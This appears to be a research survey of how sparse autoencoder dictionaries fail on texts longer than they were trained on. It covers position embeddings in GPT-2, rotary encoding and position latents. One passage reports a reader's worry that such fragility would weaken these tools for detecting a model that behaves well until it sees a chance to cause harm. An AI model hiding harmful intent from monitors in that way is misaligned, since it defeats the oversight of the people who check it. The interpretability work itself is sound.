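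Before the ReLU removes negative values, a plot of each position latent's response against token position is close to a sine wave. Only one crest rises above zero within the 128 positions used in training, so the latent activates on only one stretch of text there. The training data doesn't constrain its response at later positions, such as 300 or 700.

When Chughtai and Lau tested the dictionaries past position 128, latents that mark early positions became active again at much later ones, so the dictionary's output represented a late token as an early one. The latents for tokens had stable values up to the end of the training window, then became noisy, and some fired on the wrong tokens. For example, one latent that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also fired on the word fragment "leep" late in a text.

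### A toy example with positions on a circle

A simplified two-dimensional model shows how a position can disappear from the output or be mistaken for an earlier one. Suppose each position vector is a point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, and the 128 training positions cover angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Position 256 is then at 180 degrees and position 448 is at 315 degrees.

The toy dictionary has two position latents with a threshold of 0.5:

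- Latent A points at 0 degrees, and its activation is cos θ − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.
- Latent B points at 90 degrees, and its activation is sin θ − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.

The decoder reconstructs the vector by doubling each activation and multiplying it by the latent's direction. Within the training window, A is active below 60 degrees and B above 30 degrees, so at least one is active at every position.

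| Angle | Position | Latent A | Latent B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 64 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 180° | 256 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 315° | 448 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.59 |

At 180 degrees, cos θ is −1. The values before the cut-off are −1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so both are inactive. The reconstruction therefore leaves out the position vector entirely, and the squared error equals that vector's squared length.

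At position 448, θ is 315 degrees and cos θ is 0.71, the same as at 45 degrees. A therefore fires at 0.21, as it does at position 64, while B is inactive. During training, A was active without B only in the first 43 positions, so someone reading these latents would wrongly conclude that the token is near the start of the text.

A circle of constant size approximates most of GPT-2's positions fairly well, because the lengths of the position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens (Gibson, 2025). It is less accurate for the early positions, which take up most of Bloom's training window. The real spiral also has a third dimension that separates one turn from the next. A dictionary trained on all 1,024 positions could use this dimension to distinguish position 448 from position 64, but training on a short stretch puts little pressure on a dictionary to learn to do so.

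### How small false activations add up

A missing or misread position can't account for the whole error. Because e(t) and p(i) are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of x is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. If the dictionary reconstructed the token part perfectly but lost the position part completely, the squared error would be less than the squared length of x.

The measured error is much higher. Chughtai and Lau report that past the training window it is significantly worse than the error from a random vector of similar length. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector r is almost perpendicular to x, so

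‖x − r‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖r‖² ≈ 2‖x‖²

At late positions, the dictionary's squared error is larger than ‖x‖², the error it would have if it output zero. False activations of token latents are the likely reason.

The dictionary's 24,576 latents share 768 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and any activation overlaps slightly with thousands of unrelated latents. Training adjusts the encoder's weights and its constant b so that these accidental overlaps stay below zero and the ReLU removes them. But the training activations contained only the first 128 position embeddings, so training could not adjust for later ones. A new position embedding overlaps with the latents in new ways, and some of these overlaps rise above zero, which makes unrelated latents activate.

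Each false activation can be tiny. Suppose that x has length 1, that 300 latents fire by mistake with an activation of 0.1 each, and that their directions in the decoder have length 1. The layer-0 dictionary normally has about 12 active latents per token, and 300 is 1.2% of the total. A single false activation adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error, or 1% of the squared length of x, which is hardly noticeable. If all 300 directions are perpendicular to x and to one another, the errors add up:

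300 × 0.1² = 3

The squared error is now three times the squared length of the activation. Two hundred false activations would be enough to match the random vector.

Nearly perpendicular directions can be worse than perpendicular ones. If m false activations of size a have directions with an average overlap of c, the squared length of their sum is

m·a² + m(m − 1)·a²·c

With m = 300, a = 0.1 and an average overlap of 0.01, the second part of the sum is about 9, and the total is 12. If the overlaps averaged zero, the total would be 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how a dictionary can fail badly even when no single latent looks badly wrong. The example is also consistent with the observation that L0 rises with the error.

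A TopK dictionary limits this accumulation because its fixed k keeps hundreds of false activations from piling up. However, each false latent in the top k displaces a correct one. Gao and colleagues trained their layer-8 dictionaries for GPT-2 small on 64-token contexts, so this displacement should begin soon after token 64, though none of their experiments goes past that length.

The layer-0 result also affects how broadly the failure counts against sparse autoencoders. One reader of Anders's post took the failure as further evidence that they work poorly on data even slightly unlike their training data, which would make them unreliable for catching a model that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to cause harm. Another objected that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations. Layer 0 shows the reverse case, in which ordinary text from the same collection as the training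 data produces unfamiliar activations solely because of the position information the model adds to each token. Checking whether the text resembles the training data would not reveal the problem.

Chughtai and Lau doubt that the result matters much for modern language models, which don't use learned absolute position embeddings. They suggest that fine-tuning the dictionary on a small amount of longer text might fix it.

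### The dispute over later layers

A commenter on Anders's test suggested that the position embedding might be the whole problem, since the dictionary cannot represent vectors that were absent from its training data. Anders agreed about layer 0 but doubted that this explained the later layers. Activations there have at least ten times the norm of those at layer 0, so the position embedding is only a small part of what the dictionary must reconstruct. If the norm is 1 at layer 0 and 10 at a later layer, an unchanged position embedding contributes at most 1% of the squared norm at the later layer.

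A third participant thought the encoder's difficulty in separating real features from noise was the larger problem, and that position was only part of it. The layer-0 analysis partly reconciles these two explanations, because at that layer the unseen position vector makes the encoder mistake noise for features. A vector that makes up little of the activation's length can still do this if it pushes latents over their thresholds. Anders's 1% figure limits the error from losing the position embedding, but not the error from false activations.

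His argument also assumes that the position signal stays as small as it was at the input, although later layers could amplify it. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits a transformer's internal vectors into a position part and a context part. Earlier analyses of position embeddings had stopped at the input layer, but this paper examines later layers and reports a consistent geometry that explains the spiral shapes others had noticed.

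If the position signal grew with the rest of the residual stream, that would weaken the claim that it is too small to matter after layer 0. But a consistent shape doesn't show how strong the signal is, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

GPT-2 may also write position into the residual stream again in new directions, as well as carrying the original position embedding forward. Unfamiliar position information could then cause the failure, as the commenter says, even if Anders is right that the original embedding contributes little to later layers.

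Dictionaries for early layers did worse beyond 128 tokens than those for later layers, which could have two explanations. The position signal could matter less with depth, or it could stay strong but change more slowly along the text in later layers. If it changes more slowly, activations at token 200 would still resemble those at token 128 in the last layer, which would explain why that layer's dictionary remains usable for longer.

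### A test that could decide it

The commenter proposed adding the missing position embedding to the dictionary's output. Even at layer 0, this would restore the lost position but not remove the false activations, because the encoder would already have received the unfamiliar vector. The position embedding could therefore still be the cause even if the error stayed high.

Anders suggested giving the dictionary only the token embedding and adding the position embedding afterwards. This keeps late position embeddings out of the encoder's input, but the dictionary was not trained on activations without position embeddings either, and he expected the approach to work poorly.

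Swapping a late position for an early one avoids both problems. For a token at position 400, one would subtract p(400) from the activation, add p(60), run the dictionary, and then reverse the exchange:

x′ = x − p(400) + p(60)

x̂ = SAE(x′) − p(60) + p(400)

At layer 0, x′ is exactly the activation of the same token at position 60, so the error must return to its normal level. At later layers, the model may represent position in different directions, so the test should replace p with the average activation at that layer and position, taken over many texts. The position part of the activation is responsible if the error at layer 8 then falls back to its level inside the training window, but not if the error barely changes.

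These averages still mix the position index with the amount of preceding text. Renumbering a 100-token passage to start at position 400, with nothing in front of it, would separate them. If the commenter is right, the dictionaries will fail at every layer about as badly as they do at those positions in a full-length text. If Anders is right, the dictionaries for early layers will fail, but those for later layers will mostly recover because the passage is short.

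GPT-2 rarely if ever processes text that starts at position 400, so the renumbering could disrupt the model as well as the dictionary. Comparing the model's loss on the passage with and without renumbering would show how much it affects the model. Nobody seems to have published either experiment for the later layers, although GPT-2 small and Bloom's dictionaries are public and small enough to run on a single graphics card.

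## How well do dictionaries for rotary-encoding models hold up on longer texts?

Dictionaries for models with rotary position encoding seem to get worse slowly on long texts, whereas Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries collapsed. The best evidence is a test of Llama Scope, in which reconstruction error was 12% higher near the end of texts eight times as long as the training window. Sam Marks also saw no collapse in a small Pythia dictionary. This is partly expected in theory, because moving a passage to higher positions leaves a rotary model's activations unchanged. But adding text before the passage can still change them. Past 8,192 tokens, the only evidence is a few examples of dictionaries in use, with no error measurements.

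### Why higher position numbers alone change nothing

Rotary encoding splits each query and key vector into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at index m, it rotates the point by an angle mω, where ω is a fixed speed for that pair. Let q be a pair from the query at index m, k the matching pair from the key at index n, and R(α) a rotation by α. The pair contributes this amount to the attention score:

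R(mω)q · R(nω)k = q · R((n − m)ω)k

The two sides are equal because rotating both points back by mω doesn't change their dot product. The indices now appear only as the difference n − m. For example, if ω is 0.01, tokens at indices 10 and 30 are rotated by 0.1 and 0.3 radians, and tokens at 510 and 530 by 5.1 and 5.3. The difference is 0.2 radians in both cases.

This is why renumbering a passage leaves its activations unchanged, apart from rounding. The first layer's input contains no position information, so its output stays the same if every index goes up by 500. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors, and the same holds for every later layer.

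Rounding can matter if the code stores token indices in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. This format represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256, and near 30,000 it can store only multiples of 128, so many neighbouring tokens would get the same rotation. Some methods for extending a model's context window also change the rotation speeds according to the length of the input, which can change the scores even between nearby tokens.

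### How a rotary model can still count tokens

A rotary model can still represent how far into a text it is, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can see. At the t-th token, each of them gets a weight of 1/t. If the first token contributes a vector v₁ and the others contribute v̄ on average, the head's output is

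(1/t)·v₁ + (1 − 1/t)·v̄

The begin-of-text token contributes the same v₁ in every text, so later layers can use the amount of v₁ in the output as a measure of t, the number of visible tokens. This number doesn't change when a passage is renumbered.

The weight on the first token falls from 10% at token 10 to 0.1% at token 1,000, but then only to 0.01% at token 10,000. If position affects the activations mainly through this weight, the training data for a dictionary trained on 1,024-token texts already covers almost the weight's full range.

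The argument is weaker for heads that favour the first token, which many models use as a default target for attention. If the other tokens all have the same score and the first token's score is higher by s, the first token's attention weight is eˢ/(eˢ + t − 1). The table compares a uniform head with one where s is 7, a value chosen for illustration.

| Token | Weight on the first token, uniform head | Weight on the first token, s = 7 |
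|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

In the second head, the weight falls by 47 percentage points between tokens 10 and 1,000 and by another 42 between 1,000 and 10,000. Training a dictionary on 1,024-token texts would expose it to only about half of that change. The model's actual attention patterns therefore determine whether the signal has settled by the end of the training window.

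### The Pythia dictionary that did not collapse

Marks tested a Pythia dictionary on texts longer than its 128-token training limit. The dictionary was trained on the output of layer 1 in a version of Pythia-70M that was itself trained on deduplicated data. He suggested that his dictionary may have differed from Bloom's because Pythia uses rotary encoding, or because his training texts varied in length and the shorter ones were padded on the left.

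The encoding is the more convincing reason. Texts of varying length still contain no activations from beyond token 128, and they make low positions more common in the training pool, so they seem unlikely to help at token 500. Left padding can raise a token's index, but not above 128. Another participant in the discussion thought that changing either GPT-2's learned position embeddings or the short training texts would have prevented the failure. The Pythia result is consistent with this, because Marks's texts were just as short.

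However, this result comes from one dictionary for one small model, and Pythia differs from GPT-2 in more than its position encoding. Training a second Pythia dictionary on texts of exactly 128 tokens would rule out variable text length as a possible explanation.

Plotting error against position for two existing sets of Pythia-70M dictionaries would take little work and could also show how much the training window matters within the Pythia family. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), Marks's public set was trained with a context of 128 tokens, and the set from the research group EleutherAI with 2,049. The comparison wouldn't be clean, since EleutherAI's dictionaries saw about four times as many tokens and were made for the version of the model trained on data that wasn't deduplicated.

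*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained dictionaries for layer 8 of Pythia-160M on texts of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, but didn't use these runs to test reconstruction on longer texts. Each latent has a learned persistence coefficient, which controls how much of its activity carries over from one token to the next. The median coefficient rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 between the shortest and longest training texts, and the 95th percentile from 0.394 to 0.502.

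That stability is weak evidence about latents that track something over thousands of tokens. If half of a latent's activity carries over at each token, only 0.1% is left after ten tokens, so a 32-token text is long enough to learn a carry-over coefficient of one half.

### Llama Scope at eight times its training length

The most informative test comes from He and colleagues, who trained the Llama Scope dictionaries on texts of 1,024 tokens and then tested them on L-Eval, a benchmark of long-document tasks. They used only the documents longer than 8,192 tokens and cut each to that length, which gave 166 documents and about 1.3 million tokens. The dictionaries had no further training on long texts.

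In the last 1,024 tokens, the average error was 0.0086, a reported 12% increase over the training data. L0 rose from 50 to 55 instead of declining slightly as expected, and reportedly levelled off at around 8,192 tokens.

This is far milder than the failure of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, which Anders also tested at up to eight times their training length. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because a 1,024-token training window already contains much more context than a 128-token one. Marks's Pythia dictionary is closer to Bloom's in training length.

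Llama Scope's thresholds let L0 rise, and the extra latents may have limited the error. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries described earlier, doubling L0 from 38 to 76 cut the unexplained variance by about 18%. If Llama Scope behaves similarly, going from 50 to 55 would cut its error by about 3%, and the error would have increased by closer to 15% if L0 had not changed. This assumes that the extra latents are useful, unlike those in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

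Leaving the training window also explains only part of the 12%, because the average over the training data probably includes easy early tokens like those Lieberum and colleagues found in Gemma Scope.

### Length or a different kind of text?

L-Eval also differs in content from the training set, SlimPajama. It includes legal contracts, lectures, meeting transcripts and stories, while SlimPajama is mostly web pages. Some of these documents would probably be harder or easier to reconstruct than web pages, whatever their length.

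The size of this effect matters because the total increase is only 12%. The remaining increase is about 7% if L-Eval text is 5% harder than SlimPajama text at the same position, and about 18% if it is 5% easier. The type of text could also affect the rise in L0, since legal or technical text might activate more latents even in a short excerpt.

A better baseline would be the same 166 documents at positions just below 1,024, which would leave out the easy opening tokens. It still wouldn't fully separate length from content, because a contract's definitions come near the start and its signatures near the end.

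### Does the error really level off?

If the error has levelled off by 8,192 tokens, there is less reason to worry about texts of 100,000 tokens, but a curve that is still rising slowly can also look flat near the end of a plot. The table shows two invented error curves that start at the end of the training window and reach 12% at token 8,192. One adds 4 percentage points each time the length doubles. The other rises in proportion to the fall in 1/t, where t is the token position, so it approaches a limit.

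| Token | Increase in error, growing with each doubling | Increase in error, following 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4% | 6.9% |
| 4,096 | 8% | 10.3% |
| 8,192 | 12% | 12% |
| 32,768 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 131,072 | 28% | 13.6% |

Over the last 1,024 tokens of the test, the first curve rises by 0.8 percentage points and the second by 0.2. That difference would be hard to detect with 166 documents of very different kinds. But at Llama-3.1's full context window of 131,072 tokens, one curve predicts twice as large an increase as the other.

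The 1/t argument could explain a plateau, but nobody seems to have tested it on Llama Scope. Past token 1,024, a uniform head's weight on the first token changes by less than 0.1 percentage points in total, which seems too little to raise the error by 12% unless later layers amplify it. The weight changes much more in heads that favour the first token, but it also takes longer to settle.

Gao and colleagues' suggestion that later tokens carry more features is a rival explanation. It fits the rise in L0, and it could also produce a plateau if the model stops adding new features at some point. The plateau would then depend on the text. A contract that keeps introducing new parties and obligations might keep getting harder to reconstruct, while a repetitive server log might level off early.

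### A test that keeps the passage fixed

The comparison of related and unrelated earlier text proposed at the start could also vary the length of that text. A reasonable version would take 300-token passages from deep inside documents of more than 33,000 tokens and put 0, 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens before each one. Those tokens would be either the text that originally preceded the passage or an equally long stretch of an unrelated document of the same type. Every input would start with the begin-of-text token. This gives seven versions of each passage, since the version with no earlier text is the same in both cases.

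For a dictionary trained on 1,024-token texts, the version with 1,000 tokens before the passage is the right baseline, because it puts the passage at the edge of the training window. The comparison should also leave out the passage's first 50 or so tokens, since the abrupt change of subject may disturb their activations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Error is already high with 1,000 tokens in front and stays the same | The passage's content is hard for the dictionary |
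| Error rises equally after related and unrelated text | The amount of earlier text matters, whatever it is about |
| Error rises more after related text | The model carries information from the document that the dictionary represents poorly |
| Error rises more after unrelated text | The model is still affected by the change of subject or by the irrelevant material |
| Error rises up to 8,000 tokens but not from 8,000 to 32,000 | The plateau is real, at least up to that length |

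The test should record L0, along with the reconstruction error, both raw and divided by the variance of the activations in the same version. It should also record which latents are active, because the error could stay similar even if the dictionary uses different latents for the passage. To measure added loss, the experimenter should replace activations only within the passage. Otherwise, the result would include errors from up to 32,000 earlier tokens.

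In models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction accounts for most of the variance, so the test should also record the error outside that direction, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does.

Because each passage is compared with itself, the sample can be fairly small. If the change in error varied between passages with a standard deviation of 10%, 400 passages would give a standard error of 0.5%, small enough to detect a 2% change comfortably. The seven versions of all 400 passages total about 34 million tokens, less than 1% of the tokens in the smallest Gemma Scope training run, although long inputs need more computation per token.

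### Dictionaries used on texts past 8,192 tokens

I found no published measurement of error by position past 8,192 tokens, though one may exist outside the main papers. Some researchers have used dictionaries on longer texts for other purposes.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an ordinary per-token dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on chat conversations, to compare with a new design. They then ran the per-token dictionary on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training message. They summed each latent's activation over the whole document and looked at the descriptions of the latents with the highest totals.

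The latents listed for each document reflected some of its topics but omitted others. For a financial document of 26,920 tokens, the list included latents for stock advice, investment performance and company valuation, but none for macroeconomics. For a 30,023-token paper on computer graphics, it included latents for deep learning and academic writing, but none for computer graphics.

These gaps can't be attributed to length, because the same dictionary also found no automotive latent for a 351-token outline of an article on car safety. Adding up activations favours latents that are active on many tokens, so a specific topic can drop off the list in a short text too. The examples show that a dictionary can still produce sensible topic labels at 30,000 tokens, which would be unlikely after a collapse like GPT-2's, but they can't be used to tell a 5% rise in error from a 50% rise.

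*S3-Attention* (2026) used TopK dictionaries trained on Wikitext-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, in a retrieval method for long inputs. It tested the method on question answering and summarisation tasks whose average lengths ranged from 3,619 to 18,409 tokens, with some inputs cut at 32,000. The scores depend on whether the system finds useful passages and produces a good answer, so they are only indirect evidence about reconstruction. A latent can locate a relevant paragraph even if the dictionary reconstructs that paragraph's activations badly.

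### Sparser final states on longer inputs

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the activations themselves, using LongReason, a benchmark that keeps a question fixed while changing the amount of background text around it. For inputs of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, they measured how strongly the activation at the last token was concentrated in a few of its entries. One measure is the share of the activation's squared length that comes from its largest 10% of entries.

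Activations in the final layers became more concentrated as inputs got longer, while those in the middle layers changed little. This pattern held for Llama-3.2-1B and for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

This kind of sparsity is not the same as a low L0. It concerns the raw entries of the activation vector, whereas L0 counts the dictionary directions needed to rebuild it. A small example with four entries shows that the two can even move in opposite directions. Take a dictionary with these four directions:

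- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

The rise in L0 in Llama Scope doesn't contradict the finding about sparser final states, because an activation concentrated in fewer entries can need more latents. The activation (1, 0, 0, 0) has only one nonzero entry but needs all four latents, each with a value of ½, while (½, ½, ½, ½) is spread evenly over its entries and needs only one.

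The effect may also depend more on difficulty than on length. Jin and colleagues found the same change when they gave a model harder mathematics problems, more answer options or false background information. In one comparison, the model's state was more concentrated when a single random word preceded a question than when a relevant sentence did, even though the prompts with random words were shorter. The largest 5% of entries held 76% of the squared length with random words and 57% with relevant sentences.

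Dictionaries for the last layer most need a separate test on long texts, because that layer's activations clearly change with the input. The stability of the middle layers, where researchers often use dictionaries, is mildly reassuring. But the measures could stay the same even if the activations moved into directions absent from the dictionary's training data. For example, swapping two entries of a vector changes its direction but not its concentration. Jin and colleagues also measured only the last token of each input, so their results are weak evidence about the thousands of tokens before it.

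### Models that mix local and global attention

The arguments so far assume that every token can attend to all earlier tokens. Google's Gemma 3 models have five local layers for every global one. In the larger models, a token in a local layer can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, including itself. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 on these models but calculated their scores on texts of 1,024 tokens, which are too short for this limit to have any effect.

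On longer texts, the effect of position should depend on the layer. The first five layers are local, so at token 50,000 the first layer's output depends on only 1,024 tokens. Each further local layer adds 1,023 tokens, so the fifth layer's output depends on about 5,100. The sixth layer is global and can use information from the whole text. Dictionaries for the first few layers should therefore stop getting worse after a few thousand tokens, while those for later layers could keep getting worse.

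The local layers could also make the dictionaries' error jump just after token 1,024, even though Gemma 3 uses rotary encoding. Up to that point, every token can attend to the begin-of-text token. Past it, local heads that attend to this token by default must attend to others instead. If the training texts were also 1,024 tokens long, which is likely but not confirmed, the dictionaries were not trained on any activations from local layers that couldn't attend to the begin-of-text token. Running a first-layer dictionary on texts of 2,048 tokens would be enough to check for the jump.

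## Which latents encode position, and what do they track?

Researchers have found latents that track a token's distance from the start of the text, its paragraph or its sentence, and from the last line break. Sentences, lines and most paragraphs are short even in a very long document, so latents that reset at these boundaries rarely encounter a distance that was absent from the training texts. Latents that track distance from the start of the text don't reset, so a long input takes them past the training window. There is strong evidence that models use the signal for position within a line, but much weaker evidence that they use the others.

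### Text, paragraph and sentence position in Gemma 2

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE is supposed to use each latent rarely, so many researchers had suspected that dense latents were a training fault. The team sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by what activates them.

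To find position latents, they ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. At each token, they projected the residual stream onto the latent's decoder direction, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. They used this projection instead of the latent's activation value because they suspected the direction carries position information even at tokens where the latent is below its threshold.

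They then compared the projection with each token's distance from the start of the input, the last newline and the last full stop. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how well the order of the tokens by projection agrees with their order by distance. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. They counted a latent as a position latent if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4. This cut-off is loose, but the latents that passed it stood out clearly from the rest.

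| What the latent tracks | Distance measured from | Where it appears in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Beginning of the input | Throughout the model |
| Position in the paragraph | Last newline | Mainly before layer 10 |
| Position in the sentence | Last full stop | Mainly before layer 10 |

Paragraph latents seem to respond to more than the newline character. In one test, the team inserted extra newlines into a text purely as formatting, and a paragraph latent at layer 5 did not respond to them but kept tracking the real paragraphs. Paragraph and sentence latents are harder to tell apart because a paragraph usually ends with a full stop, so the distances they track are correlated. Some of these latents may track a mixture of both.

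The method can miss position latents. A latent that responds only to the middle of a text has a projection that rises and then falls, so its rank correlation is close to zero. A latent that covers a twentieth of all positions is active on about 5% of tokens and never enters the analysis. The results therefore show that dense position latents exist, but not how many latents encode position in total.

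Rank correlation also can't be used to predict how a latent will behave on longer texts, because it doesn't capture the shape of the curve. Suppose one latent's projection grows with the logarithm of the token position t, and another's falls in proportion to 1/t, like the attention weight of a uniform head. Both are perfectly ordered by position, so ρ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. But past the training window, the first projection would keep growing while the second would barely change. Plotting the average projection against position on texts of 8,192 tokens, the longest that Gemma 2 accepts, would show which curve the real latents resemble.

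### OpenAI's recurring latents in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest latents in several TopK dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same few latents recurred across dictionaries that differed in size and training method.

- The densest is active on about 40% of tokens, more strongly the later a token comes.
- The next is active on about 35% of tokens, more strongly the earlier a token comes, leaving out the first.
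- The third is active on about 30% of tokens and marks the first one, where its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8.

"Later" here means later in OpenAI's 64-token training texts. According to Gao and colleagues, the rising and falling latents would probably be active even more often if the TopK rule didn't cut off their lower values.

Someone who looks at random examples could easily misread the first-token latent. The first token makes up 1/64, or 1.6%, of a 64-token text, so if a latent is active on 30% of tokens, only about one in twenty of its activations is on the first token. The other nineteen are much smaller and show no recognisable pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect interference, meaning that ordinary activations overlap slightly with the first token's very long vector.

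GPT-2's position embeddings also affect whole dictionaries, beyond these few latents. The average activation of the latents rises and falls along a 1,024-token text, with two cycles at most layers, which matches the roughly two turns of the position helix. Layers 1 to 3 have four cycles, and nobody has established why. The pattern disappears if the position embeddings are all set to zero or put in random order, although both changes also make GPT-2 predict text worse. In Bloom's dictionaries for layers 0 to 3, the latents form two groups, one with high activations and one with low. The high group may be the position latents that Chughtai and Lau found at layer 0, but this is a guess.

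### One dense latent or many narrow ones?

OpenAI's rising latent covers a whole text, while the roughly 50 position latents at GPT-2's layer 0 each cover a single position or a short range. Which kind a dictionary learns depends first on how the model arranges positions in its activation space.

Suppose the model stores position as p·u, where u is a fixed direction and p runs from −1 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. A latent's value before thresholding is applied can then only rise or fall steadily with p. A latent that switches on at p = 0.2 therefore stays on until the end of the text, and no latent can respond only between 0.2 and 0.4. Activation values also can't be negative, so one latent can't cover both halves of this range. The natural solution is two latents that point in opposite directions, each active on about half of the tokens.

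Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both almost exactly opposite to their own. This held for TopK and threshold dictionaries, and for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2.

If position lies on a curve, a dictionary can represent it in more than one way. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. Four latents, pointing along the positive and negative halves of the two axes, reproduce every point exactly, and two of them are active at almost every point. Alternatively, the dictionary can space latents equally around the circle and give each a threshold high enough that only the nearest one is active.

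| Latents for the circle | Active at each token | Share of tokens on which each is active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 along the axes | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 around the circle | 1 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 16 around the circle | 1 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 32 around the circle | 1 | 3.1% | 0.3% |

With a penalty of λ for each active latent, the loss per token is 2λ for the four axis latents and λ plus an error of 0.013 for the sixteen narrow ones. The narrow latents therefore have the lower loss when λ is above 0.013. A strong sparsity penalty favours narrow latents, and their advantage grows with the number of dimensions the curve passes through, because axis latents would need about one active latent for each dimension. Dictionary size limits this advantage, since each extra latent used for position can't represent anything else.

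### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

The best-understood narrow position latents track the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to count the characters in the current line, work out how many more will fit and determine whether the next word is short enough. Its input tokens aren't labelled with their length in characters.

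The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each latent's activation at every character count, using a dictionary of 10 million latents that reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. Ten latents follow the count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and at most counts two latents are active together.

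To see what these latents approximate, the team averaged the layer-2 activations at each of the 150 counts. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents lie along this curve, and adding neighbouring latents together reproduces it closely, with slight kinks near each one. Representing the curve with an opposing pair of latents for each dimension would take up to twelve latents, with about six active on nearly every token, whereas the ten narrow latents need only two or three active at a time.

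A linear probe alone would have missed the curve. Such a probe finds the single direction that best predicts a quantity, and here it recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variance. A curve that advances steadily in one direction while twisting in others gives the same result as a straight line. Similarly, the correlations in Gemma 2 don't prove that the model stores position along a single direction, even where a projection rises with position.

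Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent the count. First, if neighbouring counts must be a distance δ apart to be distinguishable, a straight line puts the two ends of a 150-count range 149δ apart, and the largest counts need very long vectors. A curve can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. Second, the model must compare the count with the width of the line of text. If both quantities lay on a straight line, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking any particular point. With a curve, the head can rotate one quantity so that it aligns with the other just before the line of text is full.

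Their interventions show that the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's six dimensions at an early layer seriously harms predictions only where the next token is a line break. The team also took a sentence that had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42, and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only those six dimensions. The same kind of swap could settle the dispute over GPT-2's later layers.

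The count starts from whatever the attention heads treat as the start of the line, usually the last newline. In code diffs, the characters "@@" can mark a new starting point. When the team inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the line-break prediction failed. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried disrupted the prediction much less, and the disruptive ones were mostly separators or strings from code.

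These results come from one closed model and cover a range of about 40 tokens, not position in a whole document. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* applies the same wrapped-text task to open-weight models, using linear probes at each layer, and its code is public.

### Training artefacts or part of the computation?

Gao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found opposing pairs of dense latents but explain them differently. In OpenAI's dictionaries, the first-token latent always has an opposite, and the less dense latent looks uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect an optimisation failure in which the less dense latent only cancels the other's accidental activations. Sun and colleagues think the two latents in a pair together represent one line in activation space.

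The explanations differ on when paired latents should be active. A latent that cancels its partner's errors must be active on the same tokens as the partner, whereas latents for two halves of a line should be active on different tokens. In Gemma 2's middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs that were active on different tokens, often switching when the topic changed. Those latents track content, though, and nobody seems to have published the same check for position pairs. Both explanations could be right for different latents, because the first token's direction is unusually long and therefore especially likely to cause interference.

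The main evidence that dense latents reflect the model comes from retraining. Sun and colleagues took a TopK dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. Almost no dense latents formed. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents formed as usual. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents, since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

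This is good evidence that the training procedure alone doesn't create dense latents. It is weaker evidence about position latents, because layer 25 is the model's last, and many dense latents there affect the output instead, such as by favouring next tokens that begin with a certain letter. The retraining also doesn't show that the model uses the deleted directions. A transformer could carry position information that no later layer uses, since averaging over a growing number of visible tokens produces a position signal automatically.

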